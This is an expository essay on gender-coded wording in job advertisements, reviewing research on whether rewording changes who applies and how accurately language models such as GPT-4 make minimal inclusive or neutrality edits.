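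These accidental matches also make it easy to balance the count without making the text more welcoming to any applicant. Someone could add "Responsibilities depend on experience" after the engineer's sentence. "Depend*" counts as feminine too, so the text would have three masculine and three feminine words.

The problem gets worse when people use the lists outside job advertisements. *Transcending the "Male Code"* (Seaborn, Chandra and Fabre, 2023) applied the 2011 lists to chatbot training data made up of conversations about films. The researchers got 91 masculine matches and 4,237 feminine ones. Of the feminine matches, 3,801 were the word "kind", which almost always meant "type", as in "what kind of music". When they used a different dictionary, based on ratings by 175 online workers, 54% of the matches in the same conversations were masculine at the stricter cut-off. They had so little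 confidence in the first results that they checked the matches by hand and compiled a further list of 44 ambiguous words to remove. An assistant that uses a list made for job advertisements to rewrite other institutional text could make similar mistakes unless someone has checked the matches in context.

A listed word can also have the expected meaning and still be a bad reason for an edit. In DataIQ's *Finding the right words*, the writer tested Gender Decoder on a 100-word advertisement for a data scientist. The tool rated it masculine because it contained "driven", "analysis" and "analysing" but only one feminine word, "understanding". Gaucher and colleagues had offered "understanding markets" as a less masculine way to say "analyze markets", but analysis is a data scientist's job. "Lead" in the engineer's sentence presents the same problem, because the score is the same whether the word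 names a duty or is flattery.

The lists also give no warning about "young", because they concern gender, and longer lists do not necessarily solve this. Konnikov, Denier and colleagues (2022) compiled the *BIAS Word inventory for work and employment diversity, (in)equality and inclusivity* because they thought existing lists ignored context and covered little besides gender. Four of the researchers coded 160 advertisements from Britain and Canada, drawing on research about inequality at work. Their inventory includes "young", but as a pro-diversity cue about an organisation's culture, alongside words such as "vibrant" and "supportive". A tool that used the inventory could reward "young team" in the engineer's sentence.

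Experts also disagree about how to classify words by gender. "Objective" is masculine in the 2011 list and neutral in the one by Konnikov and colleagues. "Enthusiastic" is feminine in the later version of Gender Decoder but masculine in the Konnikov list. The Konnikov list also treats overtime, night shifts and travel as masculine cues because such demands can exclude people who care for a family. That concern is sensible, but an editor can't address it by replacing the word "overtime". Each list reflects a somewhat different idea of inclusion, so an employer who picks a tool also picks one of these ideas, probably without reading the list.

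### Whether the lists treat stereotypes as facts

An employer who deletes "decisive" to attract women seems to accept that women aren't decisive, or at least that the word will frighten them. A decisive woman could reasonably find this insulting. If many employers did the same, readers would also see decisiveness mentioned less often in ads for jobs open to everyone, and the old association between decisiveness and men might grow stronger. The usual shorthand for the lists adds to this concern because it leaves out the stereotypes. Gaucher and colleagues wrote about words associated with male stereotypes, but Jezebel's *The Effects Of Gendered Language In Job Ads* called "competitive" and "dominant" "male".

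Matfield anticipated this complaint in the tool's original description, which Muamaidbengt's Swedish version, *gender-decoder*, reproduces. Matfield wrote that the masculine-coded traits are not "the exclusive preserve of men" and that anyone can be self-reliant or unreasonable. The lists reflect what society expects of men and women, and an employer can take account of those expectations without sharing them.

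The experiments partly support this reply. Readers inferred from the wording that fewer women worked in a job, but women who read the masculine real estate advertisement rated their own ability about as highly as those who read the feminine one, so they did not appear to think that the masculine words described abilities they lacked. However, the experiments tested whole advertisements full of listed words, and Gaucher and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't establish which words mattered. Readers' responses to a text containing "dominant", "boasts" and "superior" are therefore weak evidence about the effect of "decisive" on its own.

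Women could also still disagree widely despite the average effect. If ratings in the real estate experiment were roughly normally distributed, a woman who read the feminine version would rate the job higher than a woman who read the masculine version about 62% of the time, compared with 50% if the wording had no effect. An editor who assumed that women dislike masculine wording would be wrong about many of them.

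Matfield's reply is a better defence of checking an advertisement than of replacing its words. A flagged word can prompt an editor to ask whether the job requires what it describes. Swapping "decisive" for "sensitive" because the employer wants more women does assume that women prefer to hear about communal traits, and it changes what the job seems to require. Gaucher and colleagues were themselves wary of this remedy, citing evidence that feminine job descriptions can lead recruiters to expect warmth and to mark down assertive women as not nice enough. An employer could attract more women this way and then reject those who would have been good at making urgent decisions.

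## Whether changing the wording changes who applies

The 2011 experiments measured how much students liked a job based on its written description. But an employer with 400 advertisements wants to know whether rewording them will change who applies, and perhaps who gets hired.

The claim that inclusive wording "works" could mean several things. It could mean a correlation, such as a larger share of women among the applicants for advertisements with fewer masculine words. But the jobs may also differ in pay or hours, and that may be what puts women off. It could mean an effect on stated interest, which researchers measure by randomly giving readers different versions of an advertisement and asking whether they would apply. Any difference must then be due to the wording, but readers can say yes without having to apply. It could mean an effect on real applications, which researchers can find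 only by varying advertisements that people can actually answer. Or it could mean an effect on hiring, which also depends on the employer's choices.

### Correlations in real advertisements

Joyce He (UCLA) and Sonia Kang (University of Toronto) counted gendered words in more than 500 postings by a large Canadian employer, all for jobs that mostly attracted men. According to UCLA Anderson Review's *Removing Words With Gender Bias in Job Ads*, women made up 41% of applicants when a posting's wording was less masculine than average and 34% when it was more masculine. The postings drew over 30,000 applicants, so the gap probably isn't chance. But the 2011 study found that employers use slightly more masculine words for jobs that men already dominate, so some gap would appear even if no applicant noticed the wording.

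Castilla and Rho's *The Gendering of Job Postings in the Online Recruitment Process*, published in Management Science, used a much larger sample of about 296,000 US postings and 487,000 job seekers over two years. The study was observational and tried to isolate the effect of wording among otherwise identical jobs. Each posting received a femininity score based on how many stereotyped words it contained. MIT Sloan's *Altering gendered language in job postings doesn’t help attract more women* reports that a one-standard-deviation increase in this score went with a 0.3% increase in the probability that a woman, compared with a man, would inquire about the job. If that is a relative change, postings that drew 1,000 inquiries from women would have drawn about 1,003 with wording one standard deviation more feminine, a difference no employer would notice.

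*Effects of gender sensitive language in job listings* (Hetjens and Hartmann, 2024) examined German job titles on the recruitment site StepStone and found that the relationship between gender-sensitive titles and women's share of page views depended on the form of the title. Employers who choose such titles may also offer different jobs. Viewing an advertisement is an even earlier step than making an inquiry, and someone who views one may not apply.

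The PNAS Nexus study *Language in job advertisements* examined who holds jobs, not who applies for them. It scored 28.6 million UK advertisements from 2018 to 2023 and compared the scores with women's share of the workforce in 189 combinations of industry and occupation. One of its 100-point scales ran from masculine psychological cues, such as "confident", to feminine ones, such as "caring". The study estimated that moving one point toward the feminine end lowered women's share by 0.26 percentage points (95% confidence interval 0.02 to 0.51). A one-point move toward family-friendly cues, such as "parental leave", raised it by 0.31 points (0.04 to 0.59). On these estimates, an employer who wanted a larger share of women would mention parental leave and stop adding words like "caring".

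The estimates depend on a doubtful assumption, however. The researchers also found that occupations with more women use more feminine psychological cues, so they had to separate the effect of wording on the workforce from the effect of the workforce on wording. They used the length of the advertisement as an instrumental variable, which must influence the workforce only through the wording. But advertisements for professional jobs may well be longer than those for warehouse jobs, and the two employ different proportions of women for many other reasons. The researchers also used length as the instrument in a separate model for each kind of cue. Length would have to affect the workforce only through psychological cues in one model and only through family cues in another, and these assumptions can't both be true. Despite the size of the sample, the results are safer to read as correlations.

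### What readers say they would do

He and Kang also asked people directly whether masculine words would put them off applying. More than half of the women said yes, and so did a third of the nearly 400 men. Participants had just seen examples of such words, so they could easily have guessed what the question was about.

In a more careful study, He and Kang compared how nearly 700 people reacted to the original and edited versions of an advertisement for an entry-level job at an investment firm. In one edit, "entrepreneurial spirit" became "willingness to pursue new and creative ideas", according to *Removing masculine defaults in the hiring process* (Cheryan and Muragishi, 2025), a commentary on the published paper. Women found the job more appealing in the edited version and had a stronger sense that they would belong there.

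Accounts of this study differ on which women the edit affected. UCLA Anderson Review, describing an earlier draft, reports that it made women more likely to apply regardless of how strongly they identified with their gender. Cheryan and Muragishi report a clear difference in appeal only among women who identified strongly with their gender. The accounts may describe answers to different questions, but an employer shouldn't assume that all women will react alike.

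Research in Spanish has tested a different edit, which replaces masculine nouns with gender-neutral wording. An engineer in Spanish is either "ingeniero" (masculine) or "ingeniera" (feminine), and job advertisements traditionally use the masculine for everyone. Del Carpio and Fujiwara (*Spillovers and Scalability in Job Ad Experiments*, 2023, revised February 2026) surveyed 546 women who had trained for technology jobs with the non-profit Laboratoria. Each woman rated two fictional advertisements, one with masculine nouns and one with gender-neutral wording, in random order. The neutral wording raised the women's stated likelihood of applying by about half a point, from 5.2 on a scale from 0 to 10.

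All of this increase came from the advertisement that the women saw second, for which the estimated effect on their likelihood of applying was about 1.3 points. For the first, the estimate was slightly negative and indistinguishable from zero (−0.27, with a standard error of 0.28). The women apparently reacted more to the contrast between the two advertisements than to the neutral wording itself.

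### Live advertisements in English

The investment firm also let He and Kang edit its real advertisement, which ran every month. They compared 22 months of applicants for the original version with 10 months of applicants after they removed the gendered wording, more than 3,000 people in all. UCLA Anderson Review reports that the proportion of women relative to men rose by 4%. The numbers of male and female applicants both grew. The additional men tended to have less typically male names, and in He and Kang's survey data, men with such names identified less strongly as men.

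This study comes closer to answering the employer's question than the laboratory studies do, because the applicants were real. But He and Kang compared one period with another and did not assign the versions at random, so something other than the edit may have caused the rise in applicants of both genders. The firm could have become better known, or other jobs could have become scarcer. And because the study covered only one advertisement, it can't show whether the same edit would help elsewhere.

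Castilla and Rho surveyed about 2,500 job seekers and then offered them a link to a part-time job as a research project assistant. They randomly assigned the roughly 1,500 people who clicked to see a feminine, masculine or neutral description of the job. The feminine one used words such as "supportive" and "sensitive", and the masculine one used words such as "assertive" and "outspoken". They also varied whether the recruiter was named Jennifer, named John or left unnamed. MIT Sloan reports that neither the wording nor the recruiter's gender had a statistically significant effect on women's probability of applying.

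The experiment could have missed a modest effect, because about 500 people read each description. If half were women, and about half of those women applied, the margin of error on the difference between two descriptions would be around nine percentage points. Everyone had also clicked the link before reading the description. Women were more interested in the job than men were, so this was hardly a job that women avoid. Together, the experiment and the observational study, which was precise but not randomised, are stronger evidence against a large effect. Castilla and Rho call the effects in both "negligible", which seems fair for the kinds of job they studied.

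### Gender-neutral Spanish

Del Carpio and Fujiwara ran a much larger field experiment with Get on Board, a Latin American job site for the technology sector. From April to November 2020, the site randomly assigned each of 2,535 new advertisements to its usual checks or to an additional edit for gender-neutral language. Staff rephrased sentences to avoid masculine nouns where they could, and otherwise gave both forms, so "ingeniero" became "ingeniera/o". Companies could opt out, but only two did. Applicants didn't know about the experiment and probably assumed that each company had chosen its own wording.

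Del Carpio and Fujiwara analysed 2,201 of these advertisements, which drew 104,680 applications. Women made up 14.6% of applicants for the unedited advertisements. The edit changed that share by an average of −0.1 percentage points (standard error 0.69), so an average gain of much more than one point is unlikely.

The researchers then considered which other advertisements an applicant would have seen. For each advertisement, they counted how many advertisements for similar jobs posted within three days of it were also in the edited group.

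| Share of similar advertisements in the edited group | Effect on women's share of applicants | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 34% or less | +3.7 points | 1.5 |
| Over 34%, up to 63% | −1.6 points | 0.9 |
| Over 63% | −0.9 points | 1.3 |

About half of the advertisements are in the middle row and a quarter are in each of the others, so the three effects average roughly −0.1. Only the 3.7-point gain is statistically distinguishable from zero.

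Del Carpio and Fujiwara attribute this to what applicants can infer from the wording. A woman who sees one gender-neutral advertisement among many masculine ones may conclude that the employer is unusual and perhaps offers flexible hours or employs more women. If most advertisements use neutral wording, she can't infer anything about a particular employer from it. This explanation would also account for the importance of contrast in the Laboratoria survey. It implies that an edit could help the first few employers who adopt it but do little once everyone has.

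The paper's first version, *Do Gender-Neutral Job Ads Promote Diversity?* (2023), also found no average effect, but it reported a benefit for in-person jobs in fields with many women applicants, such as design and digital marketing. The edit raised women's share of applicants for those jobs from 38.4% to 42.3%. Del Carpio and Fujiwara suggested that neutral wording made women expect a better atmosphere among colleagues, which would matter less in a remote job. In the 2026 version, they report no clear difference between remote and in-person jobs. Women's usual share of applicants for a type of job doesn't explain the effect on its own either, although imprecise estimates suggest that the gain for advertisements with few edited neighbours was larger in types of job that attract more women.

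The earlier finding was fragile because it came from dividing the advertisements into three groups of fields and then into remote and in-person jobs. Six independent tests at the usual 5% threshold have a 26% chance of producing at least one significant result even if the edit does nothing. The newer analysis has a better basis, because random assignment also determined how many neighbouring advertisements were in the edited group. Its pattern also disappeared, as it should, when the researchers substituted advertisements posted a month or two later. But they had already explained the same experiment differently, so the new explanation needs testing on new data.

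### Gender-fair German titles

German has the same problem with masculine nouns. *The Gender of Opportunity* (Gorny, Nieken and Trenkle, 2026) is a study of changing only the job title, for example from "Entwickler" (developer) to "Entwickler:in", which includes both forms. In 2021 and 2022, a German job platform randomly assigned 1,898 advertisements to one form or the other. Overall, the new titles had no clear effect on applications from women. The estimate was 0.4 more per advertisement, with a standard error of 0.7.

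In business and management, however, the researchers estimated 2.4 more applications from women per advertisement, which they describe as an increase of nearly 50%. They found no effect in marketing and sales or in information technology (IT) overall, and no fall in applications from men in any category.

The 50% figure is uncertain and probably too high. The 95% confidence interval runs from almost no increase to about 4.7 additional applications. The researchers used a tobit model, a type of regression for outcomes that can't fall below zero. Its coefficients describe an advertisement's underlying tendency to attract applications, not the number it receives. About 29% of the advertisements received no applications from women, and a rough adjustment for this would bring the increase closer to a third, which is still large for a change of three characters.

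Gorny and colleagues propose that such titles work best where women's expectations are neither very bad nor very good. Women who expect an IT firm to be dominated by men may not believe the title, and women looking for marketing jobs may already expect to be welcome. The results for IT jobs at companies outside the IT industry fit the theory. The new titles brought an estimated 1.9 more applications from women for those jobs, though this narrowly missed statistical significance. But the theory can explain a null result as expectations being either too bad or too good, and the researchers had not predicted which job categories would show an effect. The theory would be more convincing if it correctly predicted the results of another experiment.

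### Who gets hired

Few of these studies followed applicants to a job offer. Del Carpio and Fujiwara had hiring data for 508 advertisements on Get on Board, because some companies recorded whom they hired. The edit raised women's share of recorded hires by an estimated 13.3 percentage points (standard error 7.2) where few neighbouring advertisements were in the edited group, and lowered it by an estimated 8.2 points (standard error 4.8) in the middle range. These estimates are too imprecise to show whether the edit affects hiring, and companies that kept such records may differ from those that didn't.

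Better evidence on hiring comes from job advertisements that explicitly asked for a man, as some Austrian employers' once did. Del Carpio and Fujiwara cite a 2024 study by Card, Colella and Lalive, which found that ending this practice raised the probability of hiring a woman for such jobs by 5 percentage points, from 3%. Kuhn and Shen (2023) found that banning similar statements on a Chinese job board raised women's share of applicants by about 5 points, from 5.6%. Wording clearly can matter when employers use it to say they don't want women, but "competitive" is much less explicit.

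### Why the results differ

Much of the apparent disagreement comes from treating different kinds of edits as the same. Changing "ingeniero" to "ingeniera/o" changes whom the noun refers to, while removing "competitive" changes how the job sounds. Most English job titles, such as "engineer," already include everyone, though there are exceptions such as "salesman." An employer advertising in English therefore usually can't make the edit that succeeded in some of the Spanish and German advertisements.

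The studies also looked at different jobs. He and Kang studied postings that mostly attracted men, so women's share had more room to grow. The job in Castilla and Rho's experiment already interested women more than men. An employer whose 400 advertisements range from engineering to payroll should expect results to differ by job, and these differences may not show up in the average.

Many edits also change several things at once. "Willingness to pursue new and creative ideas" is less masculine than "entrepreneurial spirit", but it is also clearer about what the employer wants, which might attract more people of both genders, as the edited advertisement did. *Words matter*, a 2024 paper by Abraham, Hallermeier and Stein, is about removing optional qualifications and superfluous language, which an editor might also do to be inclusive. Gorny and colleagues cite it among studies that find mixed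 and often modest effects on applications. If an employer cuts a list of optional qualifications and some masculine adjectives together, a rise in applications won't show which cut mattered. The German experiment is easier to interpret because only the title changed.

Changes to the requirements may matter more than changes of tone. Del Carpio and Fujiwara cite an experiment by Coffman, Collis and Kulkarni (2024) in which a statement clarifying the required qualifications raised the probability that qualified women would apply by 28 percentage points, from 6%. Those women had already expressed interest in applying, so the figure isn't comparable with the others. But it suggests that an editor may achieve more by finding out whether a requirement is real than by replacing "competitive" with "motivated".

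### Whether readers are owed inclusive wording

An employer could reasonably want the edits even if they brought no new applicants. A woman who reads "ingeniero" has to work out that a masculine noun is meant to include her, which a man never has to do. On this view, the employer owes her a form of address that includes her, just as it owes her the correct spelling of her name, whether or not this changes who applies. Some psychological evidence supports the complaint. In experiments going back to the 1970s, people who read "he" as a generic term thought of men more often than people who read an explicitly neutral alternative.

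One reply is that a duty to address readers respectfully doesn't determine which words to use. Del Carpio and Fujiwara describe a long disagreement between the economists Martin Osborne and Ariel Rubinstein, who wrote a textbook together in 1994. Rubinstein wanted to use "he" as a neutral pronoun because he thought "she" would distract readers, while Osborne argued that readers don't take "he" to include women. In 2020 they published another textbook in two editions, one with each pronoun. Spanish speakers disagree in a similar way. "Ingeniera/o" covers women and men but leaves out people who are neither, while new endings such as the "-e" in "amigues" include them but depart further from traditional grammar. In 2022 the government of Buenos Aires banned gender-neutral forms in school lessons, claiming that they broke grammatical rules and harmed reading comprehension.

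This reply shows that the duty leaves room for choice, but not that there is no duty. The argument from respect is strongest for words that name one sex, such as "salesman", and weaker for "competitive", which describes a temperament anyone may have. Readers can fairly demand that an advertisement using "competitive" be accurate, neither inventing a requirement nor hiding one.

Inclusive wording can also make an advertisement less accurate. Women in the Laboratoria survey rated the company's culture as 25% more inclusive, and its work-life balance as 10% better, when an otherwise identical advertisement used neutral nouns. If the company is no better than others, the wording has misled them. Gorny and colleagues asked 178 people with hiring experience to design advertisements and found that support for gender equality predicted the choice of a gender-fair title better than did the belief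 that such a title would attract women. A gender-fair title therefore currently gives readers some information about the employer, and would give them less if an assistant added one to every advertisement by default. Cheryan and Muragishi warn that employees may see new wording as hypocritical if the company's culture stays the same, though they also think new kinds of recruits might begin to change it.

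### What an assistant can tell the employer

An assistant shouldn't promise that its edits will bring in more women. For English advertisements, it could say that removing words like "competitive" may make a job more appealing to some readers, but that the largest study of real behaviour found almost no difference in who inquired, and there is no good evidence of an effect on hiring. It could add that one firm received more applications, including from women, after such an edit, though the edit may not have been the reason. For Spanish or German job titles, it could say that neutral forms have attracted more women in some circumstances, but that the average effect is close to zero.

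Telling the employer that wording never matters would be equally wrong. The evidence is thin for jobs that women rarely apply for, and "salesman" specifies a gender, unlike "competitive". If the job offers flexible hours or parental leave, the assistant could suggest mentioning them, since applicants can use that information.

The employer could also run its own experiment by publishing edited versions of a random half of its 400 advertisements. In the Spanish experiment, 2,201 advertisements gave a standard error of 0.69 percentage points. If the employer's 400 advertisements varied as much, the standard error would be about 1.6 points. The employer would probably detect a five-point rise in women's share of applicants, but it could easily miss a rise of one or two points.

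## How accurately language models apply a stated standard

An employer that wants inclusive wording needs to know whether the assistant made the changes the standard calls for and left the rest of the text alone, so someone has to decide which changes the standard requires. Researchers usually start from texts that experienced editors have already corrected, have a model edit the uncorrected versions, and compare the results. Wikipedia is a good source because it keeps a public record of the changes its volunteers make under its neutrality policy, but few employers keep a similar record for job advertisements.

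### Precision and recall

Let A be the set of words the model removes from a text, and B the set the editors remove. Precision is |A∩B|/|A|, the share of the model's removals that the editors also made. Recall is |A∩B|/|B|, the share of the editors' removals that the model also made.

Suppose an experienced recruiter removes "competitive" and "young" from the sentence "You are a competitive, decisive engineer who will lead a young team and support our customers." A model removes "competitive", "decisive" and "lead". They agree only on "competitive", so the model's precision is 1/3 and its recall is 1/2. A model that deleted the whole sentence would have perfect recall, but its precision would be only 1/8. A model that removed only "young" would have perfect precision and a recall of 1/2.

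*Adapting LLMs for Minimal-edit Grammatical Error Correction* (2025) explains that tests of grammar correction usually give precision more weight because a wrong correction does more harm than a missed error. The same weighting seems right for job advertisements. Leaving "competitive" in an advertisement makes it no worse than before, but wrongly removing "lead" makes it misdescribe the job.

Neither measure depends on what the model substitutes for a removed word, so changing "competitive" to "driven" earns full credit. Both also treat the editors' choices as correct. If a second recruiter would also have removed "decisive", the same model edit would score 2/3 on both measures. When the standard is contested, these scores measure agreement with one group's interpretation of it.

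### Recognising a biased sentence

Ashkinaze, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Like an AI*, tested how well models apply the part of Wikipedia's neutrality policy that deals with biased language. They did not address the harder question of how much space each view deserves. They used Wikipedia edits from 2004 to 2019 in which an editor had reworded a passage and cited neutrality as the reason.

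In the first experiment, GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Mistral Medium labelled passages as biased or neutral. Half were originals and half were the editors' corrected versions, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. Some prompts gave no definition of neutrality, some included Wikipedia's principles, and some described the kinds of biased language in the sample. Half the prompts also included ten earlier decisions by editors on the same topic.

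The models were right 58% of the time overall. GPT-4 did best, scoring 59% without a definition and 63% with the policy, a difference that could easily be due to chance. It reached 64% when given twenty examples with explanations it had generated itself.

The models also made different kinds of mistakes. Without examples, GPT-3.5 labelled 83% of the passages biased. Mistral Medium tended to call biased passages neutral, while GPT-4 erred about equally in both directions. All three had the same passages and instructions, so these differences must come from the models' defaults, and stating the policy did not remove them.

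Emotive words seem to have driven many of the models' decisions. The models easily identified "brilliant" and "excellent" in a passage about a novel, but they also flagged a passage that only reported that an advertisement had called Barack Obama a "hypocrite". Like word lists, they tended to miss bias in passages without a loaded adjective, such as one saying that a bill "protects americans against discrimination based on their genetic information".

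A score of 64% is better than it looks, because each label depends on one editor's decision and the models didn't see the rest of the article. The editor may also have missed a second lapse in the corrected version, so a model that rightly calls it biased would lose a point. In an older study that Ashkinaze and colleagues cite, people recruited online picked out the biased word in a Wikipedia edit only 37% of the time.

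Models trained on Wikipedia editors' past decisions do much better, and Johnson and colleagues consider them well suited to assessing the tone of articles. The editors' decisions seem to contain information about the standard that the policy's text does not. An employer who writes only "make these more inclusive" gives the assistant neither a policy nor past decisions.

### Rewriting a passage that an editor has flagged

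Ashkinaze and colleagues next had GPT-4 rewrite 200 of the biased passages in four ways, for a total of 800 rewrites. In the direct method, the model received the policy and rewrote the passage. In the other method, it first critiqued the passage and then revised it to address the critique. The researchers ran each method with and without an instruction to change as few words as possible.

GPT-4 removed most of the words that the editors had removed (average recall was 0.79), but nearly two-thirds of its removals were words they had kept (average precision was 0.37). Not counting very common words such as "the", GPT-4 changed 13.9 words per passage, compared with the editors' 3.8. The editors removed more words than they added (2.4 compared with 1.4), while GPT-4 added more than it removed (8.0 compared with 5.8).

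| Method | Added instruction to change little | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critique, then rewrite | No | 0.29 | 0.89 |
| Critique, then rewrite | Yes | 0.36 | 0.82 |
| Direct rewrite | No | 0.37 | 0.77 |
| Direct rewrite | Yes | 0.47 | 0.67 |

Writing a critique first made the model more thorough but less precise, perhaps because a critique gives it more faults to correct. The added instruction had the opposite effect, even in the direct method, where the basic prompt already asked for minimal changes.

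Suppose the direct method is used on 400 advertisements, each containing five words that an expert would remove, and that these averages carry over. Without the added instruction, the model would remove about 1,540 of those 2,000 words, along with some 2,600 that the expert would keep. With it, the model would remove 1,340 of them and about 1,500 others. The instruction would prevent around 1,100 unnecessary removals but leave 200 more unwanted words in place. It is worth adding if a wrong deletion does at least as much harm as a missed word.

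Some of the extra changes were harmless, and a few were improvements. In one original passage, a clinic "can treat" many conditions. A Wikipedia editor changed this to "treats", which if anything sounds more confident, while GPT-4 changed it to "claims to treat" in one of its versions. GPT-4 arguably followed the policy better here, but the editor's version counts as the correct answer in the scoring.

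Other changes were worse. One sentence said that a language is "unfortunately" rarely used in Java because people think it is out of date. An editor changed only the word "unfortunately", but GPT-4's critique-based version also replaced the reason with the vaguer "reflecting changes in linguistic preferences". In a photograph caption, that version got credit for removing the word "noted", which described the photographer, even though it substituted a longer phrase that praised him just as much.

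Two of the researchers checked 48 rewrites by hand and found no invented facts, which is reassuring about accuracy. The most common unnecessary additions were hedges and remarks about the other side of an issue. Many small changes like these can still alter a text's stance or voice.

### When readers and editors disagree

Ashkinaze and colleagues also recruited 147 American adults, who compared the editors' corrections with GPT-4's rewrites without knowing which was which. They chose GPT-4's version as more neutral about 70% of the time and as more fluent 61% of the time. The people who answered all three training questions correctly chose GPT-4's version slightly more often, so inattention doesn't explain the result. GPT-4's version also won clearly in a small pilot study where people could answer that there was no substantial difference.

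GPT-4 therefore edited well by the readers' standard but badly by the editors'. The argument for trusting the editors' judgment is that the standard was Wikipedia's own, and they know the policy and can consult the sources. The raters saw a short passage and could not tell whether "claims to treat" was fair to the clinic. Editors also have to maintain the articles afterwards. Those interviewed for *LLMs in Wikipedia* (2025) said that model output often broke the site's policies, including neutrality, and that they modified it heavily before using it.

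However, an encyclopedia is for its readers, and editors may hold back for reasons unrelated to neutrality. Bayer and Bri suggest in *LLMs and NPOV, 20 years of user blocks, Esperanto and Volapük Wikipedias*, a research review in Wikipedia's community newspaper, that editors may make only light changes to other people's writing to keep relations friendly. If so, they left in some words they wanted to cut, which makes GPT-4's precision look lower than it should.

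This experiment doesn't show that Stray's definition of neutrality as maximum equal approval favours the readers, because the definition requires approval from people on each side of a dispute and the experiment didn't separate readers by their views. *Can AI Debias the News?* (2026) also points out that readers may distrust an article even if they accept that its language is neutral.

Readers' preferences are also a poor guide to which changes were necessary. In *Promoting equity in hiring*, 1,050 people aged 18 to 35 without a postsecondary degree compared job postings with versions modified using a free online tool. They preferred the modified versions regardless of the amount or type of change. If people like any amount of polishing, their approval cannot show whether "decisive" needed to be removed. Ashkinaze and colleagues similarly suspect that GPT-4's grammatical and stylistic changes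 influenced their raters.

Readers can judge better than expert editors how a text comes across, but editors can judge better whether a change was needed and whether the result is still true. A panel of job seekers could tell an employer that an advertisement sounds friendlier, but not whether it still describes the job accurately. An employer that judged an assistant only by readers' preferences would reward it for rewriting as much as possible.

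### Newer models

GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 date from 2022 and 2023, so these scores are weak evidence of what current models can do. More recent studies of other kinds of editing suggest that models newer than the ones Ashkinaze and colleagues tested still change too much.

*When Models Edit Too Much* (2026) tested models on computer code with bugs whose smallest fix was known. Many strong models fixed the bug but changed far more code than necessary. GPT-5.5, at a high reasoning setting, repaired 82% of the programs on its first attempt, but its excess changes were more than four times as large as those of Claude Opus 4.7. Opus combined a high repair rate with small edits, so a capable model doesn't have to edit this heavily. Code is an easier case than prose because a programmer can test whether the bug is gone.

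*Process-Oriented Evaluation of AI-Assisted Scientific Writing* (2026) tested how models improve the parts of scientific abstracts that human writers had revised. The models made wider changes than the humans, often across whole sentences. Telling the models explicitly to stay within the scope of the human edits helped but did not solve the problem, and it made them worse at improving the weakest abstracts.

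*Testing the Deliteralization Hypothesis in Human and Machine Translation* (2026) found an even larger gap when models revised human translations. Human revisers changed 52.2% of the segments, while models from the Gemma-4 and Qwen3 families changed between 87% and 99%. Humans were slightly more likely to revise passages that followed the original too literally, whereas the models tended to leave those passages alone and revise the freer ones. Because the models chose different passages to revise, making them edit less would not be enough to make them edit like humans.

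Of these newer studies, the one by Radwan, ElKady and colleagues (2026) is closest to the Wikipedia experiment. They trained two models for *UnBias-Plus*, a free toolkit for finding and rewriting biased language, and tested them on 175 biased and 175 unbiased samples from news media. The smaller model had a recall of 0.85 for biased words, and the larger one 0.71. But the larger model was better at leaving unbiased text alone, scoring 4.44 out of 5 for avoiding needless edits, compared with 3.97. Models trained for the task evidently still face a trade-off between catching all the biased language and changing too much. A third model, GPT-4o-mini, assigned the scores for needless edits, so they are less certain than the recall figures.

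Models come closer to a human reference when the rule is precise. *GeNRe* (2025) tested systems that make French text gender-neutral by using collective nouns, a rule that might turn "les soldats" (the soldiers) into "l'armée" (the army). Two trained models had a word error rate of about 5.5% against the reference versions. A system of hand-written rules and Claude 3 Opus with a dictionary of collective nouns both did slightly better. This measure is generous because models get credit for copying words that need no change, which are most of the words in a sentence. Still, the results fit the idea that part of the difficulty with "neutral" comes from the standard rather than the model's ability to edit.

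### Audits on job advertisements

Most audits of models on job advertisements examine the words a model produces, or the candidates it associates with a text, without a set of expert edits for comparison.

In *Looking for a Handsome Carpenter! Debiasing GPT-3 Job Advertisements*, Borchers, Gala and colleagues (2022) had GPT-3 write thousands of advertisements for 15 occupations, including one that began "Handsome carpenter with an eye for detail needed". They scored each advertisement by how often it used words marked as associated with men in several published lists. Prompts such as "Compose an unbiased job ad" lowered the average score by only 1.3% compared with neutral prompts.

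Further training on 127 real advertisements lowered it by 41.8%, but Borchers and colleagues had chosen those advertisements because they scored low on the same measure. The result shows that GPT-3 was much better at imitating examples than at following a one-line request. It doesn't show whether anyone would find the advertisements more inclusive. GPT-3 is now outdated, and the study tested writing from scratch, not rewriting. Still, an employer with a few dozen well-edited advertisements might get better results by supplying them as examples than by repeating the word "inclusive".

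Ding, Hu and colleagues, in *Probing Social Bias in Labor Market Text Generation by ChatGPT*, tried to measure gendered language in context. Their method hides each word of a text in turn and has another language model rank words from a masculine list and a feminine list by how likely they are to fill the gap, with 1 the most likely. The gap's score is the average rank of the feminine words minus that of the masculine ones. If the feminine words average 16 and the masculine ones 10, the score is +6, which counts as masculine. The text's score is the average over all its gaps. These scores agreed well with experts' ratings of job advertisements (rank correlation 0.85). Because each word is hidden when its own position is scored, replacing "competitive" changes the text's score only by changing the scores at surrounding positions.

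Researchers had GPT-3.5 write an application for each of more than 33,000 LinkedIn postings. Postings with more masculine language tended to get applications with more masculine language on all four dimensions measured, with correlations from 0.45 for work and family terms to 0.78 for explicit references to gender. On three of the four, the applications were also more masculine on average than the postings.

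Ding and colleagues' conclusion that the model amplifies bias is too strong. A good application repeats the vocabulary of the posting. Applicants also have to promote themselves, which could make the language more assertive whether a person or a model writes it. The overall strength of gendered language, in either direction, increased on only two of the dimensions. The correlations still matter for editing because they suggest that the wording of the source text strongly influences what a model writes.

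Chaturvedi and Chaturvedi (2025), in *Who Gets the Callback?*, gave several mid-sized open models 332,044 job postings from an Indian government website. For each posting, they asked the model whether to interview "Mr. X" or "Ms. X", who were equally qualified. The share of choices that went to the woman ranged from 1.4% for Ministral to 87.3% for Gemma. Llama-3.1 was the most balanced at 41%.

Llama-3.1 followed familiar stereotypes, choosing the woman more often when a posting mentioned empathy or flexible hours, and the man more often when it mentioned supervision, aggression or night shifts. A model with these associations might treat "lead" as a masculine word and remove it from an advertisement for a supervisor. But an editor needs to know the stereotypes to notice gender-coded words, so the associations alone do not make a model a bad editor. The résumés in *Fairness Beyond Anonymization?*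 suggest that the associations do not necessarily appear in a model's writing either. The most useful finding for an employer is probably the gap between Ministral and Gemma, which suggests that the choice of model can matter a great deal.

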